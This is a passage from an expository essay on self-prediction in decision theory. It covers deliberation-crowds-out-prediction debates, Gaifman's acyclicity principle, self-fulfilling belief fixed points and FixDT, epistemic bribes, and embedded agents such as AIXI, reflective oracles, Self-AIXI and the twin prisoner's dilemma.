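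In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the strong thesis. He argues that people are uncertain, while they deliberate, about what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. He also finds it odd to let onlookers assign probabilities to a person's choice but forbid the person, who usually has better evidence, from doing so.

### Gaps in an agent's probabilities

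Hájek's objections also bear on Reflection. Suppose that this morning you assign a probability of 0.5 to choosing red wine at dinner. If the strong thesis is true, this probability vanishes when you start deliberating at seven, and a new one appears once you have chosen. Neither change follows conditionalization. This morning's probability also can't equal your expected probability at seven, because you will have no probability for that choice then.

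Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that anyone who takes time to think has gaps like this. Their example is Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden as she thinks it over. Calling her 75% confident would be misleading, but she hasn't yet reached another figure. A simple remedy in both cases is to apply Reflection to the beliefs one will have after one finishes thinking. This morning you give probability 0.5 to ending up certain of red and 0.5 to ending up certain of white, so your expected probability for red is 0.5, as it should be.

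Liu and Price think the strong thesis contains a deeper truth, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. In the same way, you normally answer "What will I do?" by working out what to do. In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, the second question repeats the first. He will soon learn what he is going to do by deciding, rather than by looking at what he has ordered before.

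They regard much of the remaining dispute as verbal. A phone that tracks its owner's habits can assign a probability to his choosing toast while he is still deciding, so the strong thesis fails if we count the phone as part of the agent. Joyce and Levi both hold that a deliberating agent may set aside evidence about what it is likely to do. Joyce calls the agent's growing intention a belief, while Levi uses the word "prediction" only for beliefs based on evidence.

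This diagnosis works better for Joyce than for Rabinowicz, whose view that last night's evidence still supports 0.7 after deliberation begins is more than a choice of words. Liu and Price would say that the figure may remain as a record but no longer has authority. That seems true if the organiser is looking for a reason to book the hall. But if a caterer needs to know now where the organiser will probably want the food, 0.7 is still the best answer the organiser can give.

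### Reasons that refer to the choice itself

Gaifman derives the thesis from a more general rule about reasons, the acyclicity principle. An agent's reasons for choosing A may refer to A and to the other options, but not to the choosing itself, except through what the choice signals to someone else. For example, you might meet a friend at the airport, although she needs no help, to show her that you chose to come.

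Gaifman compares violations of the principle to the sentence "This sentence is false". In his Irrational Man case, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr. Z., who is trustworthy and reasons perfectly, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so it seems to earn the bonus. But if Adam takes one box to get the bonus, he is acting rationally and won't get it. The same is true if he then takes two boxes to get the bonus.

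Gaifman advises Adam to ignore the offer and take the $20. The offer has meaning, since Adam would get the bonus if he took one box on a whim, but he can't use it as a reason for taking one box. He also can't use a bonus for acting rationally as a reason. He gets that bonus by taking both boxes, but he shouldn't pay someone $11 to open the second box, because paying $11 to get $10 would be irrational and would lose him the bonus.

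The Cassandra case is closer to ordinary life. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it with $500 interest. Refusing is worth 0 to her. Lending is worth 13 if he keeps his promise, 7 if he returns only the loan and −16 if the money is lost. Eve is inclined to lend until she meets Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting people and distrusts Clive. Eve then averages Cassandra's opinion with her own.

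| Whose probabilities | Keeps promise (13) | Returns loan only (7) | Money lost (−16) | Value of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's at first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8.90 |
| Cassandra's | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −3.30 |
| Average, Cassandra weighted 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| Average, Cassandra weighted 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Eve gives Cassandra a weight of 0.8, so Eve should refuse to lend the money. But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend it. If Eve refuses, the prediction is false, Cassandra's weight falls to 0.7, and lending looks better than refusing. If Eve lends, the prediction is true, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and lending looks even worse. Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other.

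The puzzle depends on how much a single failed prediction lowers Cassandra's weight. Lending breaks even when that weight is about 0.73. If one failure lowered it only to 0.75, lending would still be worth about −0.25, and Eve could refuse without regret.

Gaifman's solution is that Eve can't use Cassandra's reliability as a reason for her choice and also use that choice as evidence of Cassandra's reliability. She should leave the second prediction out of her deliberation, keep the weight at 0.8 and refuse. The failed prediction will then count against Cassandra in later decisions.

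This gives Eve a definite answer, but the answer changes if Clive asks again the next morning. Cassandra's weight is then 0.7, so Eve should lend, although all she has learned is that she refused. She could have foreseen this the night before. She knew that if she refused, she would later give a probability of 0.35 to Clive keeping his promise, yet on the supposition that she would refuse, she gave it only 0.30. This violates the conditional form of Reflection.

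Gaifman also gives a Bayesian version in which Eve's choice is independent of Cassandra's record under Eve's probabilities. If her choice is also independent of Cassandra's reliability, Eve can conditionalize on her refusal and leave the weight at 0.8. She would then be consistent, but she would never count a failure that any onlooker would count. To count it later, as Gaifman wants, she has to stop using the probabilities she used while deciding.

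To apply the principle, the agent must also judge which facts its choice bears on. Gaifman says that Eve's choice doesn't affect Cassandra's expertise, only what Eve will know about it. A causal decision theorist would say the same about the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, whose contents are already fixed. Yet Gaifman would take only that box, because experience shows that people who do so get rich. Eve can't tell from the acyclicity principle alone that Cassandra's reliability is a different case.

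### Which later choices an agent can predict

Gaifman's ban covers only the present choice, and Levi and Joyce set the same limit. Sophisticated planners need the exemption for later choices because they reason backwards from what they expect to do. In Rabinowicz's example, player X can stop at once, so that both players get 9, or pass the move to Y. Y can stop, leaving both with 0, or pass it back to X, who then chooses whether each gets 0 or 10. If X is sure that Y will pass it back, passing is worth 10 times the probability X assigns to choosing 10 at the end, so X should pass only if that probability is above 0.9.

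The philosopher Frederic Schick would extend the weak thesis to later choices, since people can agonise over them in advance. Ramsey thought people could wonder whether they would manage to stick with something, but only by treating their future self as separate from their present one.

This distinction is harder to draw when a present decision settles a later one. Suppose the worried organiser is deciding whether to sign her contract to go outdoors after "dry". The probability of an outdoor event is 0.5 if she signs and 0 if she doesn't. By the formula for the neighbours' complaint, if she assigns probability 0.3 to an outdoor event tomorrow, she must assign 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 to signing today. So under the strong thesis, she cannot assign a probability to tomorrow's venue while she is deciding about the contract.

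She can still plan, because she needs only the two conditional probabilities, 0.5 and 0. So the ban covers whatever depends on the present choice, including later choices, regardless of when it happens. The agent can still predict what will follow from each option.

Resolutions are less clear. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* takes an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which someone who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions is thinking of running a marathon. Vavova compares her with a runner who would certainly train but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but Vavova argues that the first runner would be wrong to treat her own weakness like the lottery, because whether she trains is up to her. She should use her record to decide how to prepare, just as a smoker who knows how hard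 it is to quit should arrange support first.

The 30% is best read as the probability that the runner will train if she resolves to, so she can use it without predicting whether she will make the resolution. But it applies only if this resolution is like her earlier ones, and that partly depends on what she decides now. If she arranges to train with a friend, her record of training alone may be a poor guide.

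Levi also denies that choosing a whole plan in a decision tree is equivalent to choosing one step at a time. His reason is that an agent choosing step by step can only predict its later steps when it takes the first, whereas an agent choosing a plan treats them as part of its choice. Many arguments for expected utility assume that the two are equivalent.

The distinction between present and later choices fails if the agent can't tell which choice it is making. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at either whether he has already passed the other. To decide whether to turn off, he needs to know how likely he is to turn off at the next exit if this is the first. Rabinowicz notes that an agent in such a case will have the same beliefs and reason in the same way each time. The driver's estimate of what he will do at the next exit is therefore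 also an estimate of what he will do now. He can avoid predicting himself if he chooses a single policy for both exits, as UDT 1.1 does, because he then has no separate later choice to predict.

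## Beliefs that affect whether they come true

An agent whose beliefs affect what happens can't escape the circularity by choosing a single policy, as the absent-minded driver can. The organiser is in this position because her crew brings a tent only if she expects to be outdoors whatever the forecast.

We can describe such cases with a function f. If an agent adopts a probability p for some event, f(p) is the correct probability given that the agent has adopted p. Rain is equally likely whatever the organiser thinks, so f is constant for rain. If the agent's belief does affect the event, the agent needs a fixed point of f, which is a value of p for which f(p) = p, because any other probability becomes incorrect once the agent adopts it.

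### No fixed point, or too many

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her boss is insecure and will promote her if and only if her probability for getting the promotion is below 1/2. She is no good at pretending to lack confidence. So f(p) is 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and f has no fixed point. The sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2" has the same f.

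Alice's trouble depends on introspection. If she knows that her probability is below 1/2, she should be certain of promotion, and if she knows that it isn't, she should be certain of being turned down. Without introspection, she could coherently assign probability 1/2 both to promotion and to "my probability for promotion is below 1/2". Her boss would still turn her down, because her probability is exactly 1/2.

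At the other extreme, every value is a fixed point. Suppose the organiser writes down the probability of rain she expects to have tomorrow, and tomorrow she will copy that number without considering anything else. Reflection requires only that her probability today match the one she expects to have tomorrow. If f(p) is the probability Reflection requires today when she writes down p, then f(p) = p for every p. She can satisfy Reflection with 0.4 or with 0.99, so it doesn't determine what she should believe. The weather doesn't depend on what she writes, so she should base today's probability on her evidence about the weather and let tomorrow's follow from it.

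Other cases have a few fixed points. Suppose a festival will go ahead if at least two of three bands turn up, and each band independently turns up with whatever probability the organiser announces for the festival going ahead. If she announces p, exactly two bands come with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If she keeps correcting her announcement, beliefs near 1/2 move away from it, towards 0 or 1. If she starts at 0.6, the correct figure is 0.65. Once she announces that, the correct figure becomes 0.72, and further corrections take her to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. If she starts at 0.4, she goes to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and on towards 0. The slope of f near 1/2 is about 1.5, so each correction there multiplies a small error by about 1.5.

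### What continuity guarantees

The festival has fixed points because its f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The graph starts at or above 0 on the left and ends at or below 1 on the right, so it must meet the diagonal line f(p) = p somewhere. Alice's f has no fixed point because its graph jumps over the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this result to agents with probabilities for many propositions at once. If the set of their possible probabilities is closed, bounded and convex, any continuous function from that set to itself has a fixed point. Garrabrant and colleagues use this theorem to find prices for their market in mathematical sentences.

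We could make Alice's f continuous by having it fall steadily from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. It then has a fixed point at 0.5. But if her boss actually applies a sharp cut-off, this f doesn't describe his behaviour. Alice won't be promoted if she settles on 0.5, so the correct probability is 0. Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, defends continuity as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself, since Alice may be unable to tell whether her probability is just above or just below 0.5. This is plausible for people, but less so for a program that can print its own probabilities.

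Such a program can still get close to an answer. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim that at 10am tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Given a sequence of such claims, one for each day, a logical inductor's probabilities approach 80%, until it can't predict whether the next one will be above or below 80%.

Another approach keeps the jump but lets f return a range of values there. If f(1/2) includes every number from 0 to 1, then 1/2 counts as a fixed point. Kakutani's theorem guarantees fixed points for suitable functions of this kind. Reflective oracles do something similar when they answer borderline questions at random.

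Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that agents like Alice should suspend judgment, which Bowen represents by imprecise probabilities. But suppose the boss will promote Alice if her probability is below 1/2 or if she suspends judgment. Suspending judgment then guarantees her promotion, so she should be certain of it instead of suspending judgment. Bowen responds that in such cases it can be indeterminate which attitude an agent has.

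### Deliberating until the probabilities settle

An agent's beliefs about its own choice can also lack a stable value. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him. Suppose the man knows that Death uses an appointment book, written weeks ago from very reliable predictions of where he would be. The more confident he is that he will go to Aleppo, the more likely it is that the book lists Aleppo, and the better Damascus looks. If he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better. Neither choice is ratifiable, a term of Jeffrey's that Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* as optimal if chosen.

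Gaifman's acyclicity principle would forbid the man to reason from his own expected choice. Skyrms, in the book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, instead lets him keep revising his probabilities for his acts until they settle. One rule for doing this appears in *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), an online simulator. Let V be the average expected utility of the acts, weighted by how likely he now thinks he is to choose each. Let C(A) be the amount by which act A beats V, or zero if it doesn't. Then

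new P(A) = (k × P(A) + C(A)) / (k + the sum of C over all acts),

where a larger k makes him change his mind more slowly.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose the predictions are so good that his probability for "Aleppo" in the book equals his probability q of going there. For a causal decision theorist, Aleppo is then worth 1 − q and Damascus q. If he starts at q = 0.2, Aleppo is worth 0.8 and Damascus 0.2, so V is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and C(Aleppo) is 0.48. With k = 0.5, his new probability of going to Aleppo is (0.1 + 0.48) / 0.98, or about 0.59. Damascus now looks better, so q falls to 0.49, then rises to 0.50. With k = 1, q rises more slowly, to 0.46 and then 0.48, and never exceeds 0.5.

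His best act changes at 1/2, as Alice's prospects do. Unlike her, he has no reason to move either way at exactly 1/2, because he thinks the cities are equally good. If the journey to Aleppo also lowered his payoff by 0.2, he would settle at q = 0.4, where each city is worth 0.4.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that this doesn't depend on the particular formula, as long as the rule "seeks the good", meaning roughly that the agent raises its probability for an act exactly when the act looks better than what it currently expects to get. Continuous revision of this kind leads the man to 1/2. Revision in separate steps may oscillate, but it also converges if the steps shrink suitably over time. Armendt holds that the agent should go through this process because a rational choice should draw on all the relevant beliefs one has when making it, including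 those that come from deliberating.

Armendt uses this to answer an example by Andy Egan. Mary can shoot her rival or not. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. A certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she also doubts that she has the lesion, and shooting looks good. Egan thought it plainly irrational for her to shoot and blamed causal decision theory for recommending it. Armendt replies that once she expects to shoot, she should also expect to miss, and the theory then recommends against it. But when her probabilities settle, she thinks a hit and a miss equally likely and both options are worth 0, so the theory still permits her to shoot, which won't satisfy anyone who shares Egan's intuition.

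It is also unclear what an agent should do after reaching equilibrium. Schwarz says the man's final state could be simply a belief that he is equally likely to go to either city, or a state of indecision that some chance process then resolves. The difference matters if he can pay a small sum to toss a coin that Death can't predict. At equilibrium he gives himself an even chance of surviving in either city, so the coin seems worth nothing to him. Yet half the people who toss it survive, while nearly all those who make a predictable choice die. *Dicing with death*, a reply to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, points out that a causal decision theorist can't resolve to stay in Damascus, because leaning that way makes Aleppo look better. He remains undecided between the cities but certain not to toss the coin. This seems a bad state to end in unless whatever breaks the tie is as unpredictable to Death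 as a coin toss.

### Choosing the best self-consistent belief

Repeated correction takes the festival organiser to whichever attracting fixed point lies on her side of 1/2. In fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, she chooses among the fixed points directly. Demski credits the idea chiefly to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, and gives it two constraints:

- **Epistemic:** the agent's probabilities must be a fixed point of f.
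- **Instrumental:** among the fixed points, the agent must choose one with the highest expected utility.

If the organiser wants the festival to go ahead, she should therefore give it a probability of 1. An ordinary action can work the same way. If a robot's motor turns on exactly when the robot is confident that it will, the robot can turn it on by believing that it will. The theory then needs only parts of the world that respond to the agent's beliefs, without a separate list of actions.

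The agent also has to find out which parts respond, and Demski doubts that it could. Suppose the organiser doesn't know f, so she averages several hypotheses about it, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. She can't observe f directly, because each year she sees only whether the festival took place, not how likely it was. Suppose also that she has only two hypotheses, the true f and a rival on which the correct probability is always half of what she announces. If the rival has more than a fifth of the weight, 0 is the only fixed point of the average, so she announces 0 and the festival never happens. Both hypotheses predicted exactly that, so the rival never loses weight and she never discovers that announcing 1 would have worked.

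She is more likely to learn about an attracting fixed point once she is near it. If she announces 0.9, the correct figure is 0.97, so over the years the festival happens more often than she said, and she gives more weight to hypotheses that push her towards 1. Near 1/2, experience pushes her away, because if she announces 0.52, the correct figure is 0.53. Demski concludes that an agent might learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones, which would be a serious loss if the best outcome were at a repelling one.

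A reviewer of the essay sees no great harm in keeping to attracting fixed points, and describes an agent that watches two switches, one that responds to its beliefs and one that moves at random, without knowing which is which. When one switch keeps moving as the agent expects and the other behaves like a fair coin, the agent gives more weight to the hypothesis that it controls the first. This seems right for that example, but the organiser's rival hypothesis rules out the good fixed points from the start, and neither of this agent's hypotheses does.

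Attraction can also work against an honest agent. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs cause some of them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast. If the reporters raise each forecast to match the previous week's total, the number of runs nearly doubles in 14 weeks. The network could cut each honest forecast by 10% to calm depositors, but then its figures would no longer be its probabilities, and viewers could learn to correct for the cut.

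### Accuracy and bribes

Shaving the forecast sacrifices truth for a better outcome. Greaves showed that a similar problem arises even for an agent that cares only about having true beliefs. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses her best-known case. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she gives probability x to there being a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2.

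If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best option is to give each a probability of 0.5, so by the squared-distance measure her total inaccuracy is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her only error is then about the visible child, so her total inaccuracy is 1. Philosophers call this trade-off an epistemic bribe, and most find it irrational to accept.

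In 2013, Michael Caie described cases like Alice's in which aiming for accuracy seems to require incoherent probabilities. Suppose Alice chooses her probabilities for "promoted" and "not promoted" separately, making each as accurate as possible given how her boss will react. If she gives "promoted" exactly 1/2, she is turned down and her inaccuracy on it is 0.25, the lowest she can get. Her most accurate probability for "not promoted" is then 1, so her two probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

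Campbell-Moore shows that standards like Caie's can also require negative probabilities, or different probabilities for logically equivalent sentences, and that what they require can depend on how inaccuracy is measured. She suggests that Alice should instead use her current beliefs to judge possible beliefs. This avoids rewarding incoherence but doesn't give Alice a stable belief. If she knows that her probability is 0.3, she is sure of promotion and should prefer a probability of 1, but once her probability is 1, she should prefer 0.

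In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie isn't sure that the problems with bribes and incoherence refute the view that agents should choose beliefs for their expected accuracy, since simple theories sometimes have surprising consequences. He objects more generally that the view requires an agent to have an opinion about how accurate it would be if it adopted each possible belief. A child who can think about rain but has no concept of a degree of belief has no such opinion. The view then implies that all her possible beliefs about rain are permissible, that none are, or that we can't assess them at all, yet some are clearly more reasonable than others.

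Konek and Levinstein keep accuracy as the goal but deny that beliefs should be judged by their effects. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's comparison between a man's shopping list and the record kept by a detective who follows him round the shop. If the man buys margarine but both the list and the record have butter, the man's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. They argue that beliefs are like the record, so we should judge them by how well they fit the world, whereas we judge acts by what they bring about. If Emily wants only accuracy, making herself disbelieve in the visible child may be an effective act, but the resulting beliefs would be irrational, because she would know that beliefs that included the child's existence would be more accurate than her own.

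FixDT rejects the bribe too. The correct probability for the visible child is 1 whatever Emily believes, so the only fixed point assigns 1 to that child and 0.5 to each of the others. The instrumental constraint applies only to choices among beliefs that would be correct if she held them, so it can't lead her to adopt one false belief to make ten others accurate.

The festival organiser faces a different choice, because probabilities of 0 and 1 would both be perfectly accurate once she held them. She may as well choose the one she prefers, but she lacks evidence for it. If she now gives the festival a probability of 0.3, the correct probability is about 0.22, so a rule to believe what her evidence makes likely would move her towards 0. Richard Roth's *Counterfactualism Handout* defends an alternative to such rules and tries to answer the objection about bribes. Moving straight to 1 seems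 more like making a decision than drawing a conclusion, and Joyce thinks a decision can itself consist in becoming certain of what one will do. But the organiser doesn't control the bands as she controls her own acts, and if they take less notice of her than she supposes, her belief will be wishful thinking.

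## Agents whose model of the world includes themselves

The festival organiser could look for a fixed point because she had a formula for how the bands respond to her. An agent without a formula has to work out its effects from a model of the world that includes itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents embedded, and contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and her own choice is one of the facts she would have to model.

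### Why an agent's hypotheses leave it out

The best-known ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, resembles Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, conditionalizes on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But no program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so its hypotheses don't include any environment that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

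No program can predict this generally. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence of zeros and ones. We could then write a second program that runs the first and always outputs whichever digit the first assigns the lower probability. The second program's sequence is computable, but the first program predicts every digit wrong, much as Alice's boss makes any definite belief she has about her promotion false.

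Even an agent that considers only programs it has time to run can't predict itself by simulation. If it ran a complete copy of itself to see what it would decide, the copy would begin by running another copy, and none of them would ever finish.

Two programs that try to predict each other run into the same problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that never act at random, and each can predict the other perfectly. Then the first will choose whatever the second chooses, and the second will choose the opposite of the first, but no pair of choices can satisfy both conditions.

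### The grain-of-truth condition

An agent might still learn to predict a world that contains it if it assigns positive probability to the true hypothesis. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. Skyrms' coin observer lacked one because she never considered that the coin might be fair.

The agent's initial probability for the true hypothesis can be tiny, such as 0.001. Each observation multiplies it by the observation's probability under the true hypothesis, divided by the probability the agent gave that observation. The product of these ratios can never exceed 1,000, because the hypothesis would then have a probability above 1. So the agent's predictions can't stay much worse than those of the true hypothesis. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, with probability 1, the agent's probabilities for the whole future converge to the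 true ones. This holds even if the world keeps changing, so the true hypothesis can describe other agents who are also learning.

Kalai and Lehrer applied this to repeated games in which the players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. If every player has a grain of truth about the others and responds optimally to its beliefs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use.

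The condition is hard to meet when players reason about each other. Suppose that in repeated Matching Pennies each player thinks the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and has no initial bias towards heads or tails. The first player should then choose whichever side the second has chosen more often. But this strategy doesn't play heads with a fixed probability, so it isn't among the second player's hypotheses. If we add it, the second player's best response may change to a strategy the first player hasn't considered. Adding that strategy to the first player's hypotheses may change the first player's best response, and so on.

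We therefore need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition notoriously hard to satisfy for large sets of hypotheses, citing work by the economist John Nachbar and others.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues solve the problem by giving every program access to the same imaginary device. Computer scientists use the word "oracle" for a device that answers questions no program could answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. An ordinary oracle of that kind doesn't help here, because it answers questions only about programs that don't use it. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may use the oracle themselves. It works as follows:

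1. A program can toss coins and call the oracle. Each call asks whether some program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p.
2. If M's probability of outputting 1 is above p, the oracle answers yes. If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle can avoid contradictions by answering some queries at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and at that threshold a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle is consistent for all programs at once.

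An agent with two possible acts, 0 and 1, needs only one call to the oracle to choose between them. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities of what the two acts lead to, on a scale from 0 to 1. We write a program E that works out the results of both acts and outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no. Suppose act 0 earns $20, with a utility of 1, and act 1 earns $15, with a utility of 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

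The results of an act may depend on other agents that choose in the same way. The agents avoid an infinite loop because each makes a single call to the oracle instead of simulating the others. In Matching Pennies, the only consistent oracle makes each player choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

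The choice of oracle therefore matters when a game has several equilibria. If two drivers care only about keeping to the same side of the road, one reflective oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. A third makes each driver choose at random, so they often collide. All three oracles are consistent, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't rank the first two above the third.

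*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applies reflective oracles to agents like AIXI. These agents consider every environment that a program with a reflective oracle could generate. A program with the same oracle can compute such an agent's optimal policy, so these environments include ones that contain other agents of equal power. Each agent therefore has a grain of truth about the others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of policies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements.

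### Predicting one's own actions

An agent that plans like AIXI doesn't need to predict its own actions, because it searches through everything it could do at every later step. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an alternative called Self-AIXI, which has hypotheses about its own policy as well as its environment. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, Self-AIXI predicts how it will act later and chooses the best present act given that prediction, as Strotz's sophisticated planner does. It observes itself repeatedly choosing improvements of this kind, so it learns to expect more of them.

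Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI under certain assumptions, one of which is that its hypotheses about itself include the policy it actually follows. They didn't prove that a suitable set of hypotheses could meet this condition, but Meulemans and colleagues, and independently Wyeth and colleagues, have since used reflective oracles to construct one that does.

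Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, while the "embedded Bayesian agents" of Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Each hypothesis such an agent considers describes a whole universe and predicts both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its observations, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the world. It chooses by comparing what it expects conditional on each possible action.

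This comparison fails if the agent is already certain what it will do. It then gives every other act a probability of 0, and the formula for conditional probability yields 0/0 for those acts. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Their agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 would earn it more money, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

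1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. So is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is then provable, so the agent takes the $5.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by zero by assuming a "grain of uncertainty", which requires the agent to give every possible act a positive probability, whatever has happened so far. Like Levi's weak thesis, this rules out certainty about what one will do. Their fully optimal agent also fits Spohn's view of deliberation. It has probabilities for its own acts but plans using only the probabilities conditional on each act.

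### What the agents learn

The main convergence result assumes only a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives positive probability to the universe it is actually in. Its predictions of its own actions and its observations then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This assumption is harder to satisfy than it is for an agent outside its world, because the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior and its method of planning. Changing the prior to include the true universe can therefore change the agent's policy, and with it the true universe.

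A second result concerns repeated games in which players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Suppose every player is an embedded Bayesian agent with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and always chooses optimally by its own conditional probabilities. Then, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the players eventually reach a state in which each player's beliefs about future play are almost exactly right. Meulemans and colleagues call this a subjective embedded equilibrium.

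Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices, because experience corrects only an agent's beliefs about the actions it tries. An agent that expects any change in its behaviour to be disastrous won't experiment, so it never finds out if it is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents must also learn their rewards from experience, then any combination of non-random policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

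Self-prediction can also make an agent turn down an opportunity because it predicts that it would waste it, and so never learn that it would have used it well. The worried organiser reasons in the same way when she declines to pay for a forecast that she expects to misuse, but her prediction is correct. Catt and colleagues conjectured that a condition excluding such traps holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. They showed that Self-AIXI, and any similar agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, can settle on a policy that is not optimal by its own beliefs, even if it has a grain of truth. Agents that look further ahead as time passes avoid the problem.

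### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single game against an exact copy of itself. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing.

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect against copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. They follow causal decision theory, so they hold the other player's act fixed, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever that act is. An agent can therefore model its copy perfectly and still not cooperate with it.

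An embedded Bayesian agent that knows it is facing a copy of itself cooperates because, conditional on either action, it expects the copy to take the same action. It therefore expects to earn 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

Meulemans and colleagues also study a version in which the agents can find out that they are copies. Two identical agents play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation doesn't affect its choices. At first, each assigns probability α to the other being a copy and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool as its own.

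| | Other player is a copy | Other player is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 if it cooperates, 0 if it defects |
| Defect | 1 | 3 if it cooperates, 1 if it defects |

Cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent player, so the agent should cooperate when it assigns a probability above 1/2 to facing a copy. Suppose α is 0.1. Both agents defect in the first round, and because they are copies, they keep making the same moves. Suppose also that a policy drawn from the pool defects three times in a row against a defector with probability 0.16, and four times in a row with probability 0.1.

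The probability of four rounds of mutual defection is 0.1 if the players are copies, since that requires only one such policy, and 0.01 if they are independent, since that requires two. The odds that the other player is a copy rise tenfold, from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of about 0.53, compared with about 0.41 after three rounds. Both agents therefore defect four times and cooperate from then on.

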